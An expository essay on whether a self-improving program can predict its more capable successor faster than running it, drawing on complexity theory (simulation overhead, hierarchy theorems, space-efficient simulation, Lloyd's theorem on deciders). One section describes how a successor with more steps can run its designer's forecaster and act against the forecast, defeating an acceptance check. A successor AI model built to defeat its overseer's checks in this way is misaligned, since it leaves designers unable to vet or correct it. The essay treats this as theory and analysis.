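# Whether a system can forecast a more capable successor faster than running it

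## What would it mean to forecast a successor faster than running it?

A self-improving program rewrites itself or designs another program to take over its work. It must then accept or reject the new version, its *successor*, and knowing what the successor will do helps it decide. A *forecaster* is a program that tries to predict something about the behaviour of another program, the *target*, before the target finishes running. Here the designer is the forecaster and its successor is the target. The question is whether the designer can learn what it needs with less computation than it would use to run the successor and observe it.

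Current systems mostly evaluate a successor by running it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reviewed self-improving systems built on language models and found that even the most elaborate, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own agent code, still depend on external benchmarks. Someone runs the candidate on test problems and looks at the score. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, describe a minimal version of this practice. An automatic gate takes up to *B* candidates, runs each for at most *T* steps, and accepts the first that beats the current program's score. The gate always finishes and is never wrong about the score it measures, but it does no forecasting. It runs every candidate it checks, which can take up to *B* times *T* steps.

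Stopping a candidate at step *T* also gives no information about what it would do afterward. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which each update replaces slow correct answers with a smaller number of quick ones. With 100 test problems, the measured score rises from 0 to 50 while the number of problems the program would eventually solve falls from 100 to 50.

### The sceptical argument

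A sceptic can turn the cost of testing into a general case against looking ahead:

1. To improve itself safely, a system must forecast what its successor will do before switching it on.
2. Forecasting what a program will do takes about as many steps as running it.
3. So the system gains nothing by looking ahead.

This argument combines several published ones. On its first line, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, by the computer scientist Yampolskiy, says that testing is "necessary to evaluate redesigned code" and that nobody has worked out how a system could test for intelligence above its own level. Yampolskiy also gives a version of the second line, "An agent cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first", but he lists it among many possible obstacles to self-improvement and argues for it only briefly. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who coined the term *computational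 irreducibility* for processes without shortcuts, makes a similar claim. Northeastern University quotes him as saying that, for many computations, one can't reach the answer in fewer steps than the computation takes. But in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2003), he also gives a case with a shortcut, which is that one can find where the Earth will be in a million years by putting a number into a formula, without following the million orbits.

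In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Lloyd (2013) comes closest to proving the second line. He considers "deciders", programs that answer yes or no within a time limit, and proves that any general method for working out their decisions must sometimes take longer than the decider itself. He then describes the result in much stronger terms: "You can't short cut the decision making process." In another passage he writes that a predictor must put in as much effort "on average". The proof shows only that prediction must sometimes take longer, whereas the sceptic needs this to be true in something closer to every case.

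Related conclusions also appear in the literature. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which treats prediction as an ingredient of many other tasks, argues that runaway self-improvement will not happen if skill at prediction is very hard to improve. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a plan for self-improvement is ill-posed if it requires the system to certify its successor's generality from the inside. Neither paper addresses how much computation a single forecast takes. Moser and colleagues prove negative theorems themselves, but warn that worst-case results of this kind do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur. The first premise is also open to dispute, because under Vinge's principle a designer must approve a smarter agent's design without knowing that agent's exact future actions.

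Whether the second premise is true depends on what "forecast", "cost" and "more capable" mean.

### Programs, machines and steps

The standard model of a computer is the Turing machine. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) describes it as a set of tapes divided into cells, a head on each tape, and a finite table of rules. In one *step* the machine reads the symbols under its heads, writes new ones, changes its internal state and moves each head by at most one cell. A *program* is the table of rules, or the same instructions in an ordinary programming language. This simple model seems able to imitate any physically realizable computer with little loss of efficiency, though quantum computers are a possible exception.

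A *time bound* is the largest number of steps a program may take on inputs of a given length *n*. Arora and Barak's example is a machine that checks whether a string of *n* symbols reads the same in both directions. It copies the string to a second tape, returns one head to the start, and compares the two copies while the heads move in opposite directions, taking fewer than 3*n* steps. *Space* is the amount of memory a computation uses, here the number of cells. A machine can reuse a cell without increasing the space it uses, but every step adds to its time.

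Because a program is text, one machine can take another's program as input and run it. Alan Turing showed in his original paper that a single *universal machine* can do this for every program, according to the lecture notes for the University of Washington's *CSE 531*. A universal forecaster that has the target's program can therefore always imitate the target step by step.

Computer scientists usually compare methods by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*. A step count *f*(*n*) is O(*g*(*n*)), read "of order at most *g*", if some constant *c* makes *f*(*n*) ≤ *c*·*g*(*n*) for every sufficiently large *n*. Suppose one method of sorting a list takes *n*² steps and another takes 100·*n*·log₂*n*. On 100 items, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second about 66,000. On 1,000 items, both take about a million. On a million items, the first takes a trillion steps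 and the second about two billion, roughly 500 times fewer. The notation keeps the difference in growth but leaves out the factor of 100. This matters for the sceptic's second premise, because a forecaster that always takes a tenth of its target's steps has a step count of the same order as the target's, yet it would still be very useful to a designer.

### What the forecast has to deliver

The most demanding forecast predicts the successor's exact output, such as every move a chess program will play or every line a coding program will write. A designer might settle for forecasting one yes-or-no property, such as whether the successor will ever delete a file outside its own folder, or a probability, such as a 2 per cent chance of such a deletion in the next thousand tasks. A designer might also forecast only the final outcome, such as that the chess program will win, without predicting its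 moves.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that people cannot consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are. This claim covers only the first kind of forecast. He accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and notes that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, knew it would try to win but not which move it would choose on each turn.

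For any run that ends, the exact output also answers the other three questions about that run. Those questions often take less computation to answer, but even a single bit can require most of the computation. Lloyd's deciders output only yes or no, so for them the exact output and the yes-or-no property are the same thing, and his theorem applies to both. Properties that cover an unlimited future can be even harder to predict. Moser and colleagues prove that no procedure that always finishes can accept exactly those candidates that improve on the current program, even when "improve" means only that the candidate stops and outputs 1 on one fixed input. Letting the procedure toss coins and err up to a third of the time on each candidate doesn't remove this limit. Running the candidate doesn't always give an answer either, since a program that has not stopped yet may stop later.

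A designer can sometimes prove that a successor has a property without running it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after it has found a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility. A system that requires such a proof never accepts a false improvement if its proof system is sound, but according to Moser and colleagues, it misses infinitely many real ones.

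### Three ways to be more capable

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) separates improvement through extra resources, such as more memory or a faster processor, from improvement through new algorithms. He also lists expert knowledge of every field among the advantages an AI system might have over human programmers. A designer trying to forecast a successor is in a different position depending on whether the successor has more steps or memory, a better method, or more knowledge.

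If the successor is the old program with ten times as many steps, a designer that simulates it step by step on the old budget will get at most a tenth of the way through.

When the successor uses a better method, it is less clear whether forecasting it can be faster than running it. For example, a designer might sort in *n*² steps and its successor in 100·*n*·log₂*n*. The designer can produce the successor's exact output on any list of distinct numbers, since such a list has only one sorted order. But on a million items, this forecast takes about 500 times as many steps as running the successor. If the designer also has a proof that the new method is correct, it can state that the output will be in order without sorting anything.

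A designer that can read the successor's text has access to the facts written in it. What the successor will later learn from the world is not in the text, and a simulation will lack it too until someone supplies the same inputs. More computation cannot make up for this missing data.

### Every target or one target

Lloyd recalls that for years he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu at length and then order the same plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew all along what he would order.

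She was predicting one person she knew, and her rule would have failed on most other diners. Lloyd's theorem concerns a method that has to be right about every decider, and he proves it by constructing a case on which the method fails. The proofs of the hierarchy theorems, which establish that a larger time bound lets machines solve strictly more problems, use the same technique. In the proof by Moser and colleagues, the candidate runs the gate's code with itself as input, then makes the verdict wrong by being good if rejected and bad if accepted.

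A designer has only a handful of candidates, all of which it wrote itself, so it can leave out the worst-case program. That program therefore doesn't show that the designer's forecast must take a lot of computation. The forecast still might, because even an ordinary program with no self-reference can have no known shortcut.

### A small program and four answers

Consider a program that starts with the number 2 and repeats one operation a million times: square the number, divide by 253, keep the remainder and print it. The list begins 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236.

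A forecaster that predicts the exact output has to write down a million numbers, which takes at least a million steps no matter what it knows. It can do less arithmetic, but that makes it faster by at most a constant factor.

Finding only the last number takes much less computation. It takes 21 squarings to find that the twentieth number is 163 and the twenty-first is 4 again. The list therefore repeats every twenty entries, so the millionth number is also 163.

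We can show that 0 never appears on the list, however long the program runs, without doing any squarings. Every number on the list is the remainder when a power of 2 is divided by 253, and no power of 2 is a multiple of 253, because 253 is 11 times 23.

Without doing even 21 squarings, a forecaster can give a probability that the last number is odd. About half the numbers below 253 are odd, so it would put the chance at about one half. This forecast takes almost no computation and is reasonable, since nine of the twenty numbers in the cycle are odd, but it is of little use to anyone whose decision depends on that one number.

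All this changes if 253 is replaced by a huge number whose two prime factors are secret. The cryptographer Ron Rivest set such a puzzle, LCS35, in 1999, and its solution depends on the last number in the list. The repeat now comes far too late to help. Schmeh (2019) reports that no known method is faster than successive squaring, and that the squarings must be done one after another, so extra processors don't help. The lack of a known shortcut is weaker than a proof that none exists. The puzzle's creator also has the factors, as Rivest (2019) notes in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*. Remainders of powers of 2 repeat whenever the exponent grows by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), where *p* and *q* are the primes, so the creator can replace an astronomically large exponent with a manageable one and finish in a few thousand multiplications. As far as anybody knows, everyone else has to do about 80 trillion,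 the figure given in MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*.

The same puzzle shows why it is better to count steps than hours. Rivest intended it to last 35 years. Abadi, Ristea and colleagues (2023) record that one solver took 3.5 years on a general-purpose processor and another took two months on specialized hardware. Both computed every squaring in the chain. With the same number of steps, a forecaster on the specialized hardware would have beaten a target on the general-purpose processor by more than three years, but it would have lost that lead if the target had run on the same hardware.

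## What does it cost to simulate another program step by step?

The most direct way to forecast a program is to imitate it. A universal machine stores the target's rules, current state and tape contents in its memory, and marks where each head stands. To imitate one step, it reads the marked symbols and searches for the rule that fits them and the current state. It then writes the new symbols, moves the marks and updates the state. If the target stops, this gives its exact output, even if nobody understands what the target is for.

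The universal machine takes several of its own steps to imitate each step of the target. The extra steps are the *simulation overhead*. If the overhead is a factor of ten and both machines start together on equally fast hardware, the imitation has covered a tenth of the run when the target finishes. Plain imitation therefore gives its answer after the target does, and a larger overhead makes the delay longer.

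### Where the extra steps come from

Some of the overhead comes from searching the target's rules. If the target has a thousand rules, the search may take thousands of steps for each simulated step. That number doesn't grow as the run gets longer, so it is a constant factor for any one target.

The tapes cause a worse problem, because a universal machine has a fixed number of them and a target may have more. *Beyond Bits* (2026), an introduction to computing with real numbers, describes the classical solution of writing the target's tapes one after another on a single tape, with separators between them. For each step it imitates, the machine then has to sweep over everything written so far to find the marks. After *t* steps there may be about *t* cells to sweep, so imitating the whole run can take on the order of *t*² steps.

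In 1966 Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns reduced the time needed to simulate *t* steps to the order of *t*·log *t*, using a machine with only two tapes. Their machine keeps every simulated head at one fixed home cell and moves the tape contents past it. Each simulated tape has its own track on a shared tape, and when its head would move right, the machine shifts that track left.

The machine leaves gaps in each track because shifting a whole track would be as slow as sweeping it. On each side of the home cell, it divides the track into zones that double in size (2, 4, 8, 16 cells and so on), each half full at the start. Most shifts only disturb the nearest zones. When those are too full to take more symbols or too empty to supply them, the machine goes out to the first zone that has the needed room or symbols, then spreads the symbols so that all the nearer zones are half full again. Reaching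 a zone of 1,024 cells takes on the order of a thousand steps, but the machine won't have to go that far again for roughly a thousand moves. Over a run of *t* steps, the shifts for each zone size therefore take about *t* steps in total. There are about log₂ *t* zone sizes, so the whole simulation takes about *t*·log *t* steps. For a run of a trillion steps, log₂ *t* is about 40. The proofs of the hierarchy theorems use a simulation of this kind.

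The same sum appears when one converts a run of *T* steps into a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates. *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (Majumdar, 2026) builds such a circuit recursively. Level *j* covers 2^*j* shorter runs of about *T*/2^*j* steps each, so every level accounts for about *T* steps. There are about log *T* levels, so the circuit's size is of order *T*·log *T*.

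The logarithmic factor arises only because the universal machine has too few tapes. If it has one tape for each of the target's and a couple more for the rules and the state, the overhead is a constant factor. The same is true on a random-access machine, which can reach any memory cell by its number in one step, much as an ordinary computer does. There, the universal machine is an *interpreter* that fetches the target's next instruction, identifies its type, carries it out and advances a counter. This takes a bounded number of steps per instruction, however long the target has been running.

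The overhead can be much larger if the two machines are of different kinds. A random-access machine can imitate a Turing machine with constant overhead, according to *Beyond Bits*. In the other direction, the known simulations take about *t*² steps on a multitape Turing machine to imitate *t* steps of a random-access machine, according to *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025). A January 2026 result by Lijie Chen and Yichuan Wang, listed in the complexity theory archive ECCC under *Reports tagged with multitape Turing machine*, is some evidence that this can't be improved much. They found a function that takes a random-access machine on the order of *n* steps but takes any multitape machine nearly *n*², when both can consult the same source of random answers. This doesn't prove that the gap exists without that source.

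A language model can also act as the universal machine, by writing out the target's run as a chain of thought. Li and Wang (2026), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, prove that a suitably built transformer needs on the order of *s*^*c* written steps for each step of the target, where *s* is the memory the target uses. The exponent *c* can be made as small as desired by giving the transformer more layers and attention heads. If the target uses a million cells and *c* is 0.1, the transformer writes about four steps per target step, ignoring constants. Li and Wang construct their transformer rather than train it, and the theorem doesn't cover how reliably a trained model would follow a long run.

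### Taking the interpreter out

In 1971 Yoshihiko Futamura described a way to remove most of an interpreter's overhead. An interpreter takes two inputs, the target's program and its data. A *specialiser* takes the interpreter and the target's program, performs in advance every operation that depends only on the program, and writes out the rest as a new program that needs only the data. This is the first Futamura projection. In the second and third projections, the specialiser works on a copy of itself, producing a compiler in the second and a compiler generator in the third.

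To run the instruction "add register 3 to register 5", an interpreter has to fetch it, recognise it as an addition and extract the numbers 3 and 5 before it can add anything. That preparation gives the same result every time, so the specialiser does it once. The addition itself stays in the new program, because the values in the two registers depend on the data. A good specialiser can therefore cut the overhead until the new program takes about as many steps as the target, but specialisation does not guarantee fewer. An optimising compiler sometimes does better, but only if the target does unnecessary work that the compiler can find.

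If the specialiser also has the data in advance, it can perform every operation early, and performing them all amounts to running the target.

### Faster hardware, more processors, bigger steps

A faster processor gives a designer a lead only while the successor runs on something slower, as with the two solvers of Rivest's puzzle.

With a thousand processors, the forecaster can at best finish in about a thousandth of the time one processor would need. The processors' combined steps still count. If the total were well below the target's, a single processor could do all the work in turn and also finish before the target, so the saving would come from a better method and not from the extra processors. Many computations also don't divide up this well. Williams cites a 1970s result by Paterson and Valiant that any circuit of *s* gates has an equivalent in which a signal passes through only about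 *s*/log *s* gates in a row. For a trillion gates, that shortens the wait by a factor of about 40, but the known construction can use exponentially many gates.

The *linear speedup theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, seems to be a stronger objection to the idea that a forecast can't take fewer steps than the run. It shows that for any constant factor, say ten, a multitape machine can be converted into one that does the same job in a tenth of the steps, plus about *n* steps to recode an input of length *n*. The new machine packs several neighbouring cells into one symbol of a much larger alphabet. With 60 cells to a symbol, it reads the current symbol and its neighbours, looks up what the old machine would do over its next 60 steps, and writes the result in about six steps of its own.

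By the official count, this forecast takes fewer steps, but each step does far more. If the old machine used four symbols, the new one needs about 10³⁶, one for each way to fill 60 cells, and its table needs entries for all of them. Whoever fills in the table has to work out 60 steps of the target for every possible stretch of tape, including those the run never reaches. The successor's designer could also speed up the successor in the same way. The theorem is a good reason not to take constant factors in Turing machine steps too seriously, and one reason complexity theorists leave them out.

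### Following a large target with little memory

A forecaster may also have less memory than its target. Ordinary step-by-step simulation stores whatever the target stores, which can be about *t* cells for a run of *t* steps. For fifty years, the best general method for multitape machines, by Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant, needed about *t*/log *t* cells. Williams proved that about √(*t*·log *t*) cells are enough.

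For a run of a trillion steps, *t*·log₂ *t* is about 4 × 10¹³. If we ignore constant factors, the forecaster needs the square root of that, about 6.3 million units of memory, to simulate a target that may use a trillion. The older method would need about 25 billion.

Williams first divides the run into time blocks of *b* steps and each tape into blocks of *b* cells. A lemma of Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant lets him assume that the heads cross from one tape block to another only at the end of a time block, while increasing the running time by at most a constant factor. To recompute a time block, the simulator needs only the machine's state and head positions at the end of the previous block, and the contents of the few tape blocks under the heads. The contents of each tape block date from an earlier time block or from the start of the run.

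The simulation arranges the run as a tree. The last time block is the root, each block's children are the blocks it depends on, and the leaves hold the starting contents of the tapes. A block can appear many times. The simulator works out each part of the tree when it needs it, without ever writing the tree down, and recomputes a block's contents each time they come up instead of storing them.

Recomputing alone doesn't save memory. The obvious way to evaluate the tree goes down one branch at a time and holds *b* bits at each of the *t*/*b* levels, which adds up to *t* bits again. Williams avoids this with a procedure that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024, which reuses the same memory at every level by adding new values to whatever is already stored there.

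A small case shows how this can work. Suppose two registers hold numbers *p* and *q* that the simulator must not lose, and it wants to add the product *xy* to a third register. It can compute *x* and *y* only by adding them into the first two. The identity

*xy* = (*p* + *x*)(*q* + *y*) − (*p* + *x*)*q* − *p*(*q* + *y*) + *pq*

makes this possible. The simulator adds *pq* to the third register, adds *x* to the first and subtracts the new product, adds *y* to the second and adds the new product, then removes *x* and subtracts once more. Finally it removes *y*. With *p* = 5, *q* = 7, *x* = 2 and *y* = 3, the third register gains 35 − 49 + 70 − 50 = 6, and the first two are back at 5 and 7. It took no new memory to hold *x* or *y*, but the simulator had to compute each of them twice, once to add it and once to take it away. In a tree, this doubling happens again at every level.

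Cook and Mertz extend the idea from products to arbitrary functions by writing the functions as polynomials. Their procedure needs about *b* bits of shared memory, plus a note of about log *b* bits for each level of the tree. Shrinking the blocks reduces the shared memory but makes the tree taller, which adds notes. The two uses of memory balance when *b* is about √(*t*·log *t*). In the trillion-step example, that gives blocks of 6.3 million steps and a tree with about 160,000 levels. The notes take about 23 bits each, or 3.6 million bits in total.

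It is also unknown beforehand which tape blocks the heads will visit, so the simulator tries every possible pattern of head movements in turn. Each pattern takes only a few bits per time block to record. If a pattern is wrong, one of the blocks detects the mismatch and a failure mark passes up to the root, and the simulator tries the next pattern.

### The price in time

*Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) gives the running time of Williams's simulation as 2^O(√(*T*·log *T*)), where *T* is the number of steps the target takes. Ignoring the constant in the exponent, the number of steps needed to simulate the trillion-step target has about 1.9 million digits. Even a thousand-step target would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or roughly 10³⁰.

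The simulation is slow partly because the tree has exponentially many nodes and there are exponentially many head patterns to try. Rewriting a block as a polynomial is also slow, and Williams notes that evaluating the polynomial at a single point takes time exponential in *b*. He leaves open whether a simulator could save less memory but run much faster.

His theorem also doesn't cover random-access machines in general, which are closer to real computers. On a tape, the heads can't move far in *b* steps, so each block depends on only a few earlier ones. A random-access program can read from all over its memory in the same number of steps, and keeping track of so many dependencies uses up the memory the method was meant to save. If the addresses a program will visit are easy to calculate in advance, the theorem still applies, with some extra logarithmic factors.

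### Improvements since 2025

Williams's theorem has been peer-reviewed. Williams presented it at STOC 2025, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, and *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gives a 2026 journal version in the *Journal of the ACM*. In August 2026 the entry still listed √(*t*·log *t*) as the best known space bound for multitape machines. It also notes that a preprint claiming to remove the logarithm was withdrawn in January after its author acknowledged an error.

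The later improvements have been checked less. Yakov Shalunov's *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (2025), which circulated as an ECCC report, applies the tree method directly to a circuit with *s* gates and evaluates it in about √(*s*·log *s*) space. The bound obtained through Williams's theorem was larger by a factor of log *s*.

In a November 2026 preprint, Henzinger and colleagues remove the logarithm from the ordinary memory, reducing it to about √*T*, and cut the time to 2 to the power O(√*T*). For a trillion steps, the running time still has about 300,000 digits. Their simulator also borrows a large amount of memory already full of other data, which it must restore exactly when it finishes. For long enough runs, the borrowed memory is larger than all the memory the target could fill.

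They also describe a September 2026 preprint from OpenAI that may matter more for real computers. It reports simulating one-tape machines in about *T*^(2/5) space. Since a one-tape machine can imitate a random-access machine in about *T*² steps, this would give random-access machines a bound of about *T*^(4/5), the first to improve on *T* by a power of *T*. For a trillion steps, *T*^(4/5) is about 4 billion, while *T*/log *T* is about 25 billion. But the new bound also contains unspecified powers of log *T*, and a single factor of log *T*, about 40 at this size, would more than cancel the gain.

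Targets that toss coins need a different method, because a simulator that recomputes a block has to reuse the same tosses, and storing them all could take *t* bits. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (Ben Daniel, 2026) reduces the memory to about *t*/√(log *t*), or 160 billion units for a trillion steps, by counting how many sequences of tosses lead the target to accept. The proof relies on an Anthropic preprint that, according to Daniel, no person is known to have checked in full.

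The running time has been harder to improve. In *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, Asadi and Cleve (2026) claimed a much faster way to evaluate trees, but they withdrew the paper within a week because of a calculation error. Even if the result had been correct, Williams's simulation would still have taken exponential time, because the claimed running time was polynomial in the size of the tree, and the tree is exponentially large.

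A designer with less memory than its successor can therefore still compute the successor's exact answer in principle, but too slowly to be useful for forecasting. Simulation is more practical if the successor runs for a long time but uses little memory. For example, simulating a successor that takes a trillion steps in a million memory cells requires only about a million cells, plus room for the program, and ordinary step-by-step simulation works with the usual overhead.

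## Do the hierarchy theorems rule out a faster forecast?

Imitating a target step by step takes longer than running it, but a forecaster might use a faster method. Ruling that out would require a proof that covers every possible method, including those nobody has invented yet. The *hierarchy theorems* of complexity theory, which show that machines can solve strictly more problems with more time or memory, come closest to this. Their proofs construct a program that computes a forecaster's answer and then gives the opposite one.

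### A program that defies its forecaster

A program is text, so it can receive its own text as input. One can then ask whether a program, run on its own text, answers yes within *t* steps, where *t* may depend on the length of the text. The correct reply is no if the program answers no or has not answered by then, so every program has a correct reply, even one that never stops.

Suppose a forecaster *F* gives the correct reply for every program and never takes more than *t* steps. A *diagonal argument* shows that this is impossible:

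1. Copy *F* and swap its two answers. The new program, *D*, says yes whenever *F* says no, and no whenever *F* says yes. It takes exactly as many steps as *F* on every input.
2. Give *D* its own text. Since *F* never takes more than *t* steps, *D* answers within the limit.
3. *F*'s reply about *D* must therefore match *D*'s answer.
4. But *D*'s answer is the opposite of *F*'s reply, so *F* is wrong about *D*.

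A forecaster *F* that is right about every program must therefore take more than *t* steps on at least one of them, namely the program *D* built from *F*. The proof assumes nothing about how *F* works, so it applies whether *F* simulates its target or looks for patterns in the code.

A slower forecaster avoids the contradiction. Suppose *t* is a million and *F* takes ten steps to simulate each step of its target. To forecast *D*, *F* simulates *D*'s first million steps, which takes ten million steps. *D* is still running its copy of *F* at its millionth step, so it has not answered yet, and *F* correctly outputs no. *D* then outputs yes after about ten million steps, well past the limit of *t* steps.

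### The two theorems

This argument shows that a general forecaster needs more than *t* steps, but not how many more are enough. A theorem about time bounds requires the program that gives the opposite answers to finish within a known, larger bound.

Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) gave the first proof of this kind in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*. They measured how quickly a machine can print the digits of an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. They then built a machine whose sequence differs from that of every machine that prints its first *n* digits within *T*(*n*) steps, up to a constant factor. The new machine goes through a list of all these machines, simulates each one until it reaches a digit that it still has time to contradict, prints the opposite digit, and moves on to the next.

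Their simulation could take about *T*(*n*)² steps, so the new machine's time bound had to grow faster than *T*(*n*)². In 1966, Hennie and Stearns's two-tape simulation replaced the square with a logarithmic factor. Bun (2023), in *Hierarchy Theorems, Padding, Ladner's Theorem*, gives the sharper version:

*Time hierarchy theorem.* Let *f* and *g* be time-constructible, and let *f*(*n*)·log *f*(*n*) / *g*(*n*) tend to 0 as *n* grows. Then there is a yes-or-no problem that a multitape Turing machine can solve in O(*g*(*n*)) steps but that no such machine can solve in O(*f*(*n*)) steps.

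If *f*(*n*) is *n*, the larger bound must grow faster than *n*² in the 1965 version but only faster than *n*·log *n* in the later one. For an input of a million symbols, *n*² is a trillion and *n*·log₂ *n* is about 20 million.

The theorem for memory, which Stearns, Hartmanis and Lewis proved, has an even smaller gap:

*Space hierarchy theorem.* If *f* and *g* are space-constructible and *f*(*n*) / *g*(*n*) tends to 0 as *n* grows, then there is a yes-or-no problem that some Turing machine can solve in O(*g*(*n*)) cells but none can solve in O(*f*(*n*)) cells.

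The logarithm disappears because a universal machine needs only a constant factor more memory than its target.

A bound is *time-constructible* if a machine can calculate it within that many steps, up to a constant factor. Common bounds such as *n*² and *n*·log *n* are time-constructible. The contradicting machine needs this property to set its own clock. No procedure can always tell which programs obey the time bound, so the machine has to start every program and stop when the clock runs out. The theorem is false without this condition. Bun cites a result by Borodin and Trakhtenbrot that there is an artificial bound *f* for which raising the limit from *f*(*n*) to 2^*f*(*n*) steps lets machines solve no new problems.

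In *Diagonalization*, a draft chapter of their textbook, Arora and Barak (2006) prove one case in full, where the smaller time bound is *n* steps and the larger is *n*^1.5. Their machine *D* reads a text of length *n*, treats it as a program, and simulates that program on its own text, stopping after *n*^1.4 steps of simulation. If the program has output an answer by then, *D* outputs the opposite answer. Otherwise it outputs 0.

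Suppose a faster machine *M* always gives the same answers as *D* but takes at most *c*·*n* steps. The universal machine can simulate *M* in at most *c*′·*c*·*n*·log *n* steps, where *c*′ depends on *M* but not on *n*. This is less than *n*^1.4 for long enough texts. We can make *M*'s text as long as we like by adding material that doesn't change what the program does, such as the redundant lines of code Rao (2024) suggests in *Complexity classes, Hierarchy Theorems*. When *D* reads a sufficiently padded copy of *M*, the simulation finishes and *D* gives the opposite of *M*'s answer. So *M* is wrong about *D* on that text and on every longer copy of itself.

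If *c*′·*c* is 100, *n*^1.4 only overtakes 100·*n*·log₂ *n* when *n* is about 440 million. *M* might fail on much shorter texts, but the proof doesn't guarantee an error before that point.

This *D* is harder to forecast than the one in the four-step argument, which contains a copy of one particular forecaster. A designer could predict that earlier program by running the same forecaster and reversing its answer, which takes exactly as many steps as the program itself. The hierarchy theorem's *D* reverses the answer of whichever program it receives as input, so every sufficiently faster method gets at least one of *D*'s answers wrong.

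The space theorem also gives a minimum time for forecasting some programs that use little memory. It shows that there is a problem a machine can solve in *n* cells but not in substantially fewer. If a multitape machine could solve that problem in *t* steps, Williams's simulation could solve it in about √(*t*·log *t*) cells, so *t* must be at least about *n*²/log *n*. Ignoring constants, forecasting a successor with only a million cells can therefore take at least about 50 billion steps by any method.

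### When a successor can defy its predecessor

Suppose a designer's forecaster takes at most a million steps, and the successor can take ten million. The successor contains the forecaster's program and its own code, and it can run the forecaster using five steps for each of the forecaster's steps. It therefore computes the forecast within five million steps and has at least five million left to do the opposite. Having more steps is enough extra capability for the successor to make the forecast wrong.

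A target with a limit of 100,000 steps can't rerun a million-step forecast, because it has to stop before the forecast finishes. The designer can imitate that target completely in 500,000 steps, so it can always forecast it correctly. For targets with limits between 200,000 and a million steps, full imitation doesn't fit into the designer's million-step budget, and the target can't rerun a forecast that uses the whole budget. Neither argument settles whether the designer can always forecast these targets correctly.

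Having more steps does not by itself make a successor act against its designer's forecast. A person or training process would have to produce a program that works out the forecast and does something different.

Even then, the designer can let the forecaster answer "I don't know", which Lloyd notes is the honest alternative to a wrong answer when a decision is unpredictable. A forecaster that gives this answer when it reaches its time limit is never wrong about *D*. If the designer rejects every candidate that gets this answer, *D* will be rejected, but so will some good candidates.

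Better tools don't help the forecaster if the successor has them too. Arora and Barak point out that the diagonal argument relies only on the facts that programs are text and that one machine can simulate another without much overhead. Both remain true if every machine can consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers some difficult question in a single step. The defiant program consults the oracle whenever the forecaster would, and still does the opposite of what the forecaster predicts.

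If only the designer has the oracle, the successor can't rerun the forecast and this construction fails. Private information can have a similar effect. A target that doesn't know the secret primes in Rivest's puzzle can't repeat the creator's short calculation to learn the creator's prediction.

### What Lloyd's theorem says about "average" decisions

Lloyd applies the 1965 argument to decision-makers of any kind. He gives every decision-maker a number *d* and every problem a number *k*, and sets a time limit *T* that depends on the lengths of both numbers. If a decision-maker hasn't answered by the limit, its answer counts as no. In his example, a dog that hasn't decided to flee by a certain point must fight.

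A general method for predicting decisions would fill in a table with one row for each decider and one column for each problem. Lloyd uses a diagonal argument, reversing the entries for decider 1's answer to problem 1, decider 2's answer to problem 2, and so on. If the method always finished within *T*, some decider that finishes within *T* would produce these reversed answers, so they would need a row in the table. But they differ from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second column, and so on for every row. So no general method can always finish within *T*.

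The proof doesn't show how often a general method must take longer than the decider, or that it must take *much* longer. Lloyd cites Hartmanis and Stearns for an upper limit of order *T*² on the method's time, and the 1966 simulation lowers this to about *T*·log *T* for any one decider.

Lloyd's stronger claim about effort "on average" doesn't follow, because an average depends on how likely each decider is, and the proof doesn't include those probabilities. Suppose a forecaster recognises a pattern in nine targets out of ten and can predict those in a hundredth of their steps. It has to imitate the tenth, which takes five times as many steps as the target itself. If all the targets run for the same number of steps, the forecaster needs on average 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 5, or about 0.51, of a target's steps, even though it sometimes takes longer than the target, as the theorem requires.

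Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, overgeneralise in the same way when they say Lloyd shows that prediction "typically" takes more time than the decision. Lloyd is more careful elsewhere. Adapting a saying attributed to Abraham Lincoln, he writes that one can predict some deciders all the time and all deciders some of the time, but not all decisions all the time. This version is consistent with Lloyd's wife forecasting his lunch order.

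Lloyd also observes that simulating a decision usually takes less computation than simulating the whole organism making it. The same may be true of a successor. Suppose only one in a hundred of its steps goes into the decision the designer cares about, and the designer can isolate those steps. If simulating each one takes five steps, the forecast takes a twentieth as many steps as running the successor. This is consistent with the theorem, because *T* counts only the steps of the decision.

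The speed of a prediction matters to a designer choosing between a forecast and a test run, but Krumm and Müller argue that it doesn't matter for free will. They imagine a computer in a safe that simulates a cook's choice of breakfast and may finish before or after he has cooked it. Either way, the cook has the same reason to wonder whether his thoughts had any part in the choice.

### Stored answers

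The hierarchy theorems concern problems with infinitely many inputs, so they can't show that any single run is hard to forecast. Suppose a successor will run for a trillion steps on one particular input and then output yes or no. Either a tiny program that always outputs yes or one that always outputs no will give the correct answer in a single step.

The designer doesn't know which program to use, and finding out may take as much computation as the run. A time bound doesn't include that work, because it counts only the steps a program takes once someone has found it.

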